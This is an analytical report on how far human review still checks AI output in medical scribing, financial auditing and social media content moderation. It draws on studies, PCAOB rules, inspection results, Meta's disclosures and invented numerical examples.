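The time saved is small compared with the time a careful check takes. If a hospital persuaded its clinicians to spend one more minute reading each draft, the average saving would disappear. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* reported that proofreading sometimes offset the time they had saved. Andrews expects employers to respond to scribes by giving clinicians more work, which would leave less time for review. Visits at the five health systems rose modestly, but clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saw about one more patient a week.

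Human review can make a large difference when clinicians have time for it. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not carry over to AI scribes, because their errors usually read well, while speech-recognition errors often leave a sentence that makes no sense.

### Can hospitals check signed notes?

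A hospital can still sample notes for quality after clinicians sign them. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds per draft to complete the UC Davis questionnaire, and the researchers suggest also tracking how many notes clinicians edit heavily or not at all. UCSF collects feedback that physicians submit in the scribe's app and is building language models to pick out serious safety problems. Both hospitals' ratings come from the clinicians who used the drafts, so they can't be used to find errors those clinicians missed.

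A stronger test would be for someone other than the signing clinician to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. Finding no serious errors in about 300 notes would rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Listening to 300 visits of 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, which a large hospital could manage occasionally if it kept the recordings. Reading transcripts would be faster, but the reviewer would miss the software's transcription errors.

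AI could do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. They are less confident that AI judges can detect omissions, the most common problem at UC Davis.

### What billing audits can catch

US insurers generally pay for office visits based on a code for the visit's complexity, with level 5 the highest. Auditors read the note to see whether it supports the code. They can catch a high code on a note with too little detail, but they usually can't tell whether the note describes what happened. If a scribe adds a discussion of treatment options that never took place, the bill looks better supported.

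Some AI scribes also suggest billing codes, according to a scan of the technology by ASPE, the US health department's policy office. The same software may then produce both the code and the note that supports it, so the note is no longer an independent check on the bill.

Billing levels have risen at hospitals that use AI scribes, but how much of the rise the scribes caused is uncertain. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards higher billing codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. Much of that period came before the current scribes. The five health systems in the time study, for example, introduced theirs from June 2023. The American Medical Association also revised the rules for choosing these codes in 2021, which alone could have raised billing levels.

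Trilliant Health thinks fuller documentation is the likely cause. One of its researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, says clinicians had probably been billing too little, partly for fear of violating the False Claims Act, a US law against false claims for government money. On this view, scribes let clinicians charge for work they were already doing. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls insurers' accusations of inappropriate billing unsubstantiated and points out that hospital patients have become older and sicker.

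Estimates of the extra revenue differ by a factor of six. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated $167 a month per clinician at Medicare's rates, which they link to the rise in visits. With about two extra visits a month, that is roughly $79 per visit, within the range Medicare pays for routine visits, so their estimate is little evidence that clinicians charged more for the same care. However, it includes clinicians who had access to a scribe but rarely used it, and it ends in August 2025.

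Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson institute agreed that billing levels had risen, particularly in 2025. Good data for that year were not yet available. Coders could directly test whether the higher bills reflect work that clinicians did by assigning levels to a sample of visits from the recordings alone and comparing them with the levels billed.

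Some insurers are already acting without such evidence. Since October 2025, Cigna, a large US insurer, has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to a policy brief in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* cited in HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. This may deter clinics from billing inflated codes on notes with little detail. But it also rewards longer notes, which gives clinics another reason to use an AI scribe, and it doesn't check whether those notes are accurate.

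### Who answers for a signed note?

A signature still assigns responsibility. Brady (2026) explains in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes, whether or not AI wrote the notes. Brady found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, though a physician and lawyer quoted in the article cautioned that there may be cases that are not public.

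The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the notes are safe. For a case to become public, a patient would have to suffer harm, trace it to the note and sue, and lawsuits often take years. Researchers have no good alternative way to count these harms. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 journal editorial by Leung, Coristine and Benis, pointed out that nobody was systematically collecting data on clinical errors or patient harm caused by AI scribes.

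The risk of a lawsuit can still encourage clinicians to check their notes, and the interviews at UC Irvine suggest that it affects what they write. But it may lead them to look more for phrases that could look bad in court, such as an overconfident diagnosis, than for symptoms that the scribe left out.

If a case reaches court, an AI-drafted note may be less useful as evidence than one the clinician wrote. A September article in Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognize their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Such a clinician could not confirm from memory that the note was accurate. Hospital systems can preserve the draft and the final version, so a lawyer might be able to show that the clinician changed nothing. That would not show whether the clinician had read the draft and found it correct.

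## Is an audit stronger when software tests every transaction?

Someone who audits a medical bill often has only the clinician's note to go on, while someone who audits a large company's accounts can face millions of ledger entries a year, far more than anyone could read.

These auditors give an opinion that provides reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, so the auditors don't promise that every entry is right. Auditors of most large US companies also give an opinion on internal controls, such as a manager's review of unusual payments.

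Since small errors don't change the opinion, auditors can examine a sample. They might take 60 sales and trace each one to the customer's order, the shipping document and the payment. A random sample of that size will usually include an error if 5% of the entries are wrong. But if only 100 entries in a million were wrong, the sample would include one only about 0.6% of the time. Auditors partly make up for this by also checking large or unusual items.

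Full-population testing, which runs an automated test on every transaction instead of a sample, is more likely to find rare errors. However, the software examines each entry in much less depth than an auditor who reads the contract behind it.

### From ledger to flag

Auditors first extract the data from the company's accounting system and check that it is complete and accurate. They then choose criteria for flagging entries. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) gives examples such as sales above a certain amount, transactions processed by certain people, and sales whose shipping date doesn't match the invoice date. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US-listed companies.) The software applies the criteria to every entry. Auditors then investigate the flagged entries and decide whether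 they reveal a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. They can ask managers for an explanation, but under PCAOB standards an explanation alone is not enough evidence.

Software can analyze every ledger entry without auditors testing each one. EY, one of the "Big Four" firms that audit most large companies, loaded about 480 billion lines of US clients' ledger data into its analysis tool in a year, according to its *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025). If the tool had wrongly flagged even 1% of those lines, each of EY's 13,804 US audit staff would have had about 350,000 false alarms to investigate. EY says its auditors instead look for trends and anomalies and use them to plan the audit. The PCAOB's research likewise found that auditors mainly used such tools to identify where misstatements were likely, though they increasingly used them for the testing itself.

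### Ten thousand flags

Suppose a company makes 1,000,000 entries in a year and 100 of them are wrong. The auditor's tool catches 90% of the wrong entries and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 112 points to a real error. An auditor who dismissed every flag without looking would judge 99.1% of them correctly but catch no errors.

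At ten minutes per flag, investigating all of them would take about 1,680 hours. The auditor could instead investigate a random sample of the flags or make the tool stricter. Under the table's assumptions, a stricter tool would wrongly flag 0.1% of correct entries but catch only 70% of incorrect ones.

| What people investigate (invented example) | Items | Hours | Errors among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
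| A random sample of all entries | 300 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Every flag | 10,089 | 1,682 | 90 |
| A random sample of the flags | 300 | 50 | 2.7 |
| Every flag from the stricter tool | 1,070 | 178 | 70 |

The software helps, since 300 flagged entries contain about 90 times as many errors as 300 random ones. But an auditor who samples 300 flagged entries will see fewer than three of the 100 errors on average, and about 7% of the time will see none. The audit file could still truthfully state that the tool had tested every entry.

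If three of the 300 sampled flags were real errors, the auditor could estimate that there were about 100 real errors among all the flags, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 290. That estimate would not include errors that the tool had missed.

Whether such an estimate is good enough depends on the money involved. A hundred errors of $200 each come to $20,000, which is trivial for a large company, while a single false sale of $50 million may not be. Auditors therefore have reason to investigate the largest flagged transactions first, but a fraudster who expects this could split a false sale into many small ones.

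In this example, part of the checking has moved to whoever sets the tool's criteria, because under the stricter setting no person ever sees 20 of the errors. The rest has moved to whoever decides which flags to pursue.

The errors a tool misses may also be the ones that matter most. A tool that compares invoices with shipping records will pass an invented sale if the fraudster invented a matching shipping record. For this kind of test, the PCAOB suggests that auditors may also need to examine a sample of evidence from outside the company, such as customers' orders and cash receipts. So auditors may still need to sample even when the software flags nothing.

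### What the US rules require

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments changed two auditing standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risks. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for a company that uses the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first one covered.

The change to AS 1105 covers information a company receives from outsiders and passes to the auditor electronically, such as customers' orders. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company altered it or the controls that are supposed to protect it. To test for alterations, the auditor can, for example, compare orders in the company's system with the originals customers sent. A different date format would be harmless, but a changed amount or a deleted order would not. The rules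 already required similar checks on data the company produces itself.

Checking the company's data matters more when software tests every transaction, because any flaw in the data affects the whole test. An investor group told the PCAOB that it worried about auditors relying too much on technology-assisted analysis. Inspectors had already found cases in which auditors using such tools did not properly evaluate the company's data or the items the tools had identified.

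AS 2301 now requires auditors who identify items for investigation to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or control weaknesses. Auditors who test only selected items must also consider whether the remaining ones could contain a material misstatement. Another change to AS 1105 requires an auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes to achieve both. For example, a tool that finds unusual payments to new suppliers may help identify risks. To show that the payments were genuine, the auditor must test that too, perhaps by matching each one to an approved order and an invoice.

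Several commenters asked the PCAOB whether auditors could sample the flagged items or had to test them all. The PCAOB declined to set a rule because circumstances vary too much, but it allows auditors to group flags in some cases. For example, an auditor might find that many differences between invoices and payments come from exchange rates, and that the company has accounted for them correctly. Testing them as a group could then be enough. Grouping could clear thousands of false flags at once, but it would also clear any real error that looked the same.

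Commenters also asked whether a test of every entry would be sufficient if it raised no flags. The PCAOB again left this to the auditor's judgment.

That flexibility is reasonable, since a rule requiring auditors to investigate every flag would encourage them to choose tools that raise fewer. But it leaves the hardest decision to auditors, who have little commercial reason to spend longer on it. The PCAOB cites research suggesting that most companies would like their auditors' use of data analysis to lower fees. If auditors cut fees in line with the time they save, they have none of that time left to investigate flags.

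The amendments cover data analysis in general and do not address matters specific to AI. In 2023, fewer than 7% of the analysis tools at the six largest US firms used AI, blockchain or robotic process automation, so most were more conventional software. An auditor can explain exactly why a rule about mismatched dates did or did not flag an entry, but it can be much harder to explain why a machine-learning model gave one entry a high risk score and passed another.

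### What the PCAOB heard in 2026

The PCAOB got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public to help shape its plans for 2026 to 2030. The request included a question about how to update auditing standards for AI, according to an article from CalCPA, California's professional association for accountants. Firms assume that existing standards allow them to use AI, but according to the article, the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. The PCAOB's chief auditor is also setting up a process for handling new questions about AI in audits.

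Dozens of organizations and individuals responded. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that auditors wanted more guidance on AI. The Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to provide it. The accounting firm RSM asked inspectors to focus on whether auditors had used sound judgment in critical areas, not just on "documentation formalities or minor technical departures".

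Other respondents cared more about what audits should catch. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wanted more attention to fraud, complex valuations and managers' review of controls. S&P Global, a credit rating agency, wanted more information on how auditors performed in areas that depend heavily on judgment. Testing every transaction helps least with some of these subjects. For example, software can check whether a company calculated a valuation correctly from its forecasts, but not whether the forecasts are realistic.

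Inspectors who focus on judgment will still depend on documentation. Documentation can be a formality, but if the file doesn't explain why an auditor dismissed 9,000 flags, the inspector has little basis for assessing the auditor's judgment.

### Did technology improve EY's inspection results?

EY's recent inspection results look like strong evidence that technology improves audits. Each year the PCAOB examines parts of selected audits and reports those in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports this deficiency in 18 of the 64 EY audits inspected in 2024 (28%) and three of the 64 inspected in 2025 (5%).

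EY told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that the improvement was the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, which began in 2024 and included what EY calls traditional AI. EY's chief technology officer for audit in the Americas said the firm began introducing generative and agentic AI only in 2026. EY's 2025 report already listed at least three tools that used generative AI, so that start date may not be exact. But the inspected audits mostly covered accounts for 2024, so the newer tools can't have had much effect.

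Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, puts the odds at one in 6,000 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

A change in how the PCAOB selected audits doesn't explain much either. Each year, the PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team looking at particular topics chose the other four. It also examined similar parts of the accounts in both years. Inspectors found problems with revenue in nine of 44 audits in 2024 and one of 42 in 2025. The PCAOB still warns against comparing years, because the particular audits and the focus of its inspections change.

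However, the other large firms improved too. The table shows deficiency rates for the six largest US firms, compiled by Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
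| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC together had 32 deficient audits out of 191 in 2024 and 17 out of 192 in 2025, so their combined rate fell by nearly half. If EY's rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have had nine or ten deficient audits in 2025 instead of three. On this rough comparison, more than half of EY's improvement matches a trend its main competitors shared. The rest may reflect something EY did, or the fact that it started with the worst record of the four. Technology could also have contributed to the shared trend, since the other firms were investing in it too.

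EY also made changes that had little to do with software. Its US audit staff grew by 20% between the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, though some of that growth may come from moving IT specialists into the audit practice. EY gave complex subjects such as business combinations to central teams and did more work before the end of clients' financial years. Average training was about 100 hours per person in both 2023 and 2024, then fell to 84 in 2025. When the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) discussed the previous year's improvement at large firms, its examples were more in-person work, training, expert support and supervision, not technology.

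The largest fall in deficiencies was in audits where EY had not sufficiently tested whether a client's controls worked, from 13 in 2024 to two in 2025. In one of the 2025 cases, a company's staff reviewed the budgets behind its sales incentives, but EY did not examine how they decided whether the budgets were reasonable. The auditor's job there is to find out whether the staff's review was thorough. Software that scans ledger entries can't do that, although better software may have given auditors more time for it.

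### Were the inspectors less strict?

The rates could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient. Kramer points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The 2025 results also came out later than the previous year's, and the four firms' reports had different dates. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings after firms objected, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

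EY's forecast is evidence against a large late change in the number of deficient audits. In October 2025, before the new board members took office in February 2026, EY said it expected a deficiency rate below 10%, based on inspectors' written comments, which means at most six of the 64 audits. The final number was three, so later decisions could have removed at most three audits from the count, unless EY had already allowed for findings it expected to overturn. The forecast doesn't rule out that inspectors raised fewer problems in the first place. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate changed the bill.

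To find out, the PCAOB could mix audit files from 2024 and 2025 and have experienced inspectors assess them without knowing the original findings. If these inspectors found as many problems in the later files as in the earlier ones, the original inspectors had probably become less strict. Measuring the effect of technology would instead require comparing similar audits at the same firm that relied on the tools to different degrees.

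Even a real fall in deficiencies would not prove that fewer misstatements escaped. A deficiency means the auditor lacked evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB reviewed 312 audits at the six firms in 2025, and only one led a company to restate its accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry. The inspected audits are also unrepresentative, because the PCAOB mostly picks risky ones. None of the 12 EY audits it picked at random in 2025 were deficient, but with so small a sample, the true deficiency rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

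Restatements come closer to counting the errors that audits missed. Of all the companies EY audits, 15 restated their annual accounts in its 2024 fiscal year to correct material errors, and seven did in 2025. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Restatements also correct earlier accounts, so many of those seven probably concern audits from before the improvement.

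### Do firms measure whether the tools help?

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest UK audit firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) approve these tools for use. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Big Accounting Firms Fail To Track AI Impact on Audit Quality*.

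This makes it harder for a firm to credit technology with better audits. It doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, and a firm may test a tool carefully before approving it. But a tool that works well in testing can still add little if auditors dismiss its correct flags. The FRC says the benefits depend on reliable results and on auditors routinely using the tools as intended. It encouraged firms to define measures of the tools' effect. A press report reposted by CAalley says firms had begun to modernize their oversight since the review started.

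One useful measure would be the share of dismissed flags that turn out to be real errors. In the invented example, suppose the auditor investigates 2,000 of the 10,089 flags, finds 60 errors and dismisses the other 8,089 flags, 30 of which are real errors. That is about one in 270, so a second auditor who rechecked 300 dismissed flags at random would find no errors about a third of the time. A firm would have to combine results from many audits to get a reliable figure. The largest firms could do this because their teams share the same tools.

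Firms could also add known errors to a copy of a client's data, then count how many the tool flags and how many of those the audit team confirms. Tracking only how often teams use a tool would be easier, but it would measure coverage rather than whether the tool improves audits.

The FRC published its first guidance on AI in audits alongside the review. ICAS, a professional body for accountants, reports in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the FRC has also issued guidance on emerging AI tools, with examples such as summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts. ICAS says this guidance leaves ultimate responsibility with the human auditor. That doesn't show whether the tools make audits better.

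### How do inspectors check a tool's work?

PCAOB inspectors can check the audit a second time, but only after the auditor has issued an opinion. They work from the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures. They don't have direct access to the company's books or managers, so they generally can't establish whether a tool missed a false sale. They can check whether the auditor tested the data, chose sensible criteria and had good reasons for dismissing items the tool flagged.

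An audit file must contain enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded. The FRC also expects documentation for AI tools, and its guidance covers how to describe a tool, how the firm approved it and what training teams received. A CalCPA article says that recent PCAOB inspections found firms using AI to detect unusual entries without recording how they had calibrated it or assessed its false alarms. The article doesn't identify the inspections, and none of the serious deficiencies in EY's 2025 inspection report are of this kind.

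CalCPA cites a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors who demand too much documentation could make AI-assisted work more expensive to defend than manual sampling. Auditors might then go back to samples of 60, which are easy to document but very unlikely to catch rare errors.

Many firms support a PCAOB plan to focus inspections on each firm's own quality controls. Inspectors could then examine one tool thoroughly instead of looking at traces of it in dozens of audit files. But they would learn less about how individual teams use the tool, including which flags they dismiss, so they would still need to look at some individual audits.

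Inspectors may eventually use AI themselves. In May 2024, an outside group that advised the PCAOB suggested that the board try using AI to assess audit files and set up trials with firms to learn how testing every transaction would work in practice. The PCAOB published these recommendations in September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *How the PCAOB Can Promote Technology Use in Auditing*).

Firms are also applying AI to the files that inspectors read. EY uses its newer tools to check the quality and consistency of audit documentation, and plans to have AI agents help prepare the work, with people reviewing it. These tools could expose gaps in the evidence while there is still time to fill them. They could also produce a well-written explanation for a flagged transaction that nobody properly investigated, and an inspector who sees only the file would have trouble detecting the missing investigation.

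## What is left for people to decide when AI moderates most online content?

Content moderation on large social media platforms long worked much like an audit, in which software can flag an entry but a person usually decides what the flag means. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now has language models make many of the decisions that moderators used to make. Someone now also has to judge whether the model was right to remove a post or leave it up.

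Platforms publish most posts without approving them first, so moderation usually begins once a post is online. In the older process, automatic detectors looked for violations, and users reported posts that the detectors missed. The detectors removed the clearest cases and queued the doubtful ones for a moderator, who judged each one against the platform's written rules. Many moderators worked for contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one that Meta used. Users whose posts were removed could appeal, and another moderator might then review the post.

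In the newer process, a language model applies the rules and decides. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the jobs that people keep: writing the rules, training and testing the models, and monitoring the results. Meta compares a model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than the current methods. People also make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, and they handle reports to law enforcement.

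Appeals over a single post are not on that list. Users can still appeal, but Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide the case.

Much of the human judgment has therefore moved to wording the rules and choosing the test cases. Each of these decisions now matters more, because a model that misapplies a rule can get the same kind of post wrong in every country at once, while one moderator's misreading affects only some posts. Errors in large systems can also appear suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed during what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period. Meta doesn't say which system had the bug.

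### How much better are Meta's new systems?

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It gave several results from early tests:

- The AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower.
- It stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
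- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

In the first result, the AI may have caught more violations because it examined many more posts, which would not show that it judges a given post better. If the AI and the reviewers examined the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, since the AI can't have caught more than all of them. For the scam figure, Meta doesn't say how many honest users the system also blocked. The 7% figure is the least impressive but may be the most informative, since it comes from a broader test and measures what users saw.

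The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to about 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. If moderators were already seeing only half of their former cases of those types, their remaining cases would fall by about another 80%, to a tenth of the original number.

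These figures are shares of the work that used to go to people. AI's share of all moderation must be higher, because the older detectors already removed many posts without human review.

In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. These gains are far smaller than those announced in March for sexual solicitation, so that announcement probably featured areas where the AI did unusually well. The 13% advantage could also depend on how strict the definition of an error is, as the error rates of medical scribes did.

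Meta employees who spoke to the newspaper said that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects this criticism and disputes that its motive is to save money, although the change could save billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. One model's test results don't carry over to another, so each switch requires a new comparison with skilled reviewers.

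### Are the remaining human jobs safe?

TikTok has cut moderation staff too, including people whose work AI depends on. In July 2026 it put 667 jobs in Dublin at risk, about 40% of its Irish workforce (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). It also planned 321 new roles there that affected staff could apply for. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that records large job cuts, puts the planned loss at around 300 jobs, mostly in trust and safety, the division that handles moderation.

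TikTok planned to divide this work among AI, outside vendors, offices in other countries and the new Dublin roles, according to internal messages described in The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). One employee had seen a marked increase in the use of AI but did not consider it the main reason for the cuts. It would therefore be wrong to count all 667 jobs as lost to AI.

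Meta describes rule-writing and evaluation as the work that people will keep, but some of the people doing that work at TikTok were at risk of losing their jobs. In an open letter that Israel quotes, the staff's union said that those at risk included the specialists who write TikTok's rules, experts in local languages and markets, and people who deal with child abuse and violent extremism. The cuts also affected a team that labels data for AI. TikTok planned to move quality assurance to other regional hubs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*.

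If equally skilled people take over the work elsewhere, users may notice little difference. TikTok told GMX that it wanted its teams to stay "scalable and agile" and that it was creating hundreds of specialist roles in Dublin. But TikTok organizes moderation by language, so a team in Dublin may serve speakers of its language all over the world. A general policy expert in another office can't easily replace someone who knows which joke is really a threat. Meta, by contrast, says its new AI systems can understand slang and local culture, and that they work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Even a mediocre model may be an improvement for a language that had no moderators. But if a language already has a good team, the company would need results for that language, rather than a global average, to show that the model is at least as good as the team.

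TikTok had cut moderation jobs elsewhere before the Dublin cuts. Israel reports that it dismissed 300 moderation staff in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025. It also proposed cutting more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London, according to the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, which published a letter asking Parliament to investigate.

Telus International, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract to moderate content for Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs. FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination. The layoffs are weak evidence of what AI replaced, because they came before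 Meta's March announcement and the lawsuit is about workers' rights.

Automation can both help and harm moderators. The job can involve hours of looking at violence and abuse, and Meta says that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. That is a good argument for automation, but someone still has to look at such material to label it for training and testing. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 Time investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier version of ChatGPT. Automation may greatly reduce the number of people exposed but leave those who remain with a larger share of the worst material. It also puts people out of work. RMIT says that more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs when Meta abruptly ended a contract in February 2026.

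Unions and former staff also warn that users will be less safe. One former Meta trainer argues that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). Meta's public data don't show a general decline in safety so far. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, found that the prevalence of most kinds of violating content, meaning their share of all views, stayed about the same. The exception was violent and graphic content, which rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% of views on Facebook, or by roughly a third, and by about half on Instagram. Meta attributes this to real-world events. That is plausible, but weaker moderation could produce the same rise, and prevalence alone can't show which was the cause.

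### What can European transparency data show?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automation to decide. Platforms must also publish how many moderation decisions they automated, how many users complained, and how many decisions they then reversed, along with indicators of the automation's accuracy and error rate. The largest platforms report twice a year. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta has moved its global reports to the same schedule.

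The number of automated decisions measures how much work the machine does, and a wave of spam can make it jump. The published error rate is more useful, but it depends on who labelled the sample and how. Complaints and reversals are easy to misread, though they look like the best outside check because the users who complain don't work for the platform.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in six months, 90,000 of them wrongly. One in ten users who wrongly lost a post complains, and so does one in 100 of those who broke the rules. In the first column, appeals are careful. Of the posts users complain about, the platform restores 80% of those it wrongly removed and 5% of those it rightly removed. In the second column, hurried reviewers, or a model that repeats the first model's mistakes, restore only 30% of the wrongly removed posts that users complain about. In the third, appeals are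 careful and the platform wrongly removes only 20,000 posts.

| Invented example | Careful appeals | Weak appeals | Careful appeals, better removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 90,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Complaints | 18,100 | 18,100 | 11,800 |
| Decisions reversed | 7,655 | 3,155 | 2,090 |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 42% | 17% | 18% |
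| Wrongly removed and never restored | 82,800 | 87,300 | 18,400 |

In the first column, 9% of removals are wrong. The platform could truthfully report that it reversed 42% of the decisions users complained about, or fewer than 1% of its removals. Neither figure is the error rate, but critics would probably quote the first and the platform the second.

The other two columns are more worrying for anyone following these reports over time. The success rate of complaints falls to nearly the same level whether the platform gets much better at moderation or much worse at hearing appeals. The number of complaints helps distinguish these two cases, because it falls only in the first. But it would also fall if the platform hid the appeal button or users gave up on appealing.

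Complaints reveal even less about violations that a platform leaves online. The Act lets people complain when a platform rejects their report of a post, but no one can complain about a harmful post that was never reported.

### When does a person really decide a complaint?

The Digital Services Act allows a platform to automate its first moderation decision, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make these "solely on the basis of automated means". This gives European users a right that Meta, in its general description of its new system, does not promise for individual posts.

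The rule doesn't set how long a person must spend on a complaint or what they must look at. A platform could show an employee the post, the model's decision and a button to confirm it. Someone who handles 400 complaints in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds per complaint. That may be enough to judge an obvious nude photo but not a sarcastic remark about a local politician.

For human involvement to mean much, the reviewer needs to know the language and see the post in context, along with the user's objection and the rule the post supposedly broke. They must be free to overrule the model without justifying it to a manager each time. Ideally they would also form a view before seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't prime their judgment, as happened with the checks on the hospital wards.

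The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review some of its decisions, raised these problems well before language models took over moderation. In 2021 it ruled on a Brazilian Instagram post showing breast cancer symptoms. An automated detector had removed the post for nudity, although the rules allowed such images for raising awareness. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when automation had acted against their posts, and let them appeal to a person in nudity cases. It also asked for continual audits of a representative sample of automated removals, and for figures on how many automated removals human reviewers later reversed. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups issued in 2018, also call for appeals to a person who took no part in the first decision.

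Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 Oversight Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Because that figure includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore, it doesn't show how many Meta has carried out. Meta has made some measurable progress on explaining its decisions to users. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that nearly all users now get a notice when Meta restricts their content for violating local law. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, which will test the kind of appeal that Meta still reserves for people.

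The platforms' main counterargument is scale. Few users would want to wait weeks for a careful human answer about a post that matters today, and Meta's AI support assistant can typically respond in under five seconds. Meta says the assistant makes it easier to see why a post came down and to track an appeal. A fast answer is valuable when it is right, but a user who accepts a plausible, mistaken explanation will not file the complaint that might have exposed the error.

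### Who decides what counts as an error?

Meta claims that its models make fewer errors than people, but people still decide what counts as an error. To measure error rates, experts usually label a set of posts carefully, and both the model and ordinary moderators are scored against those labels. Meta's comparison with its most experienced reviewers appears to work this way. According to heise online, the models also learned from people, as their training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

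Human review produced such labels as a by-product. Each time a moderator overruled a detector or another moderator, the company learned about a possible mistake. If language models take over 90% of the reviews for some kinds of content, most of those disagreements disappear. The old labels also go out of date as slang changes and scammers adopt new tricks. A company could then record fewer errors because fewer people are in a position to notice them.

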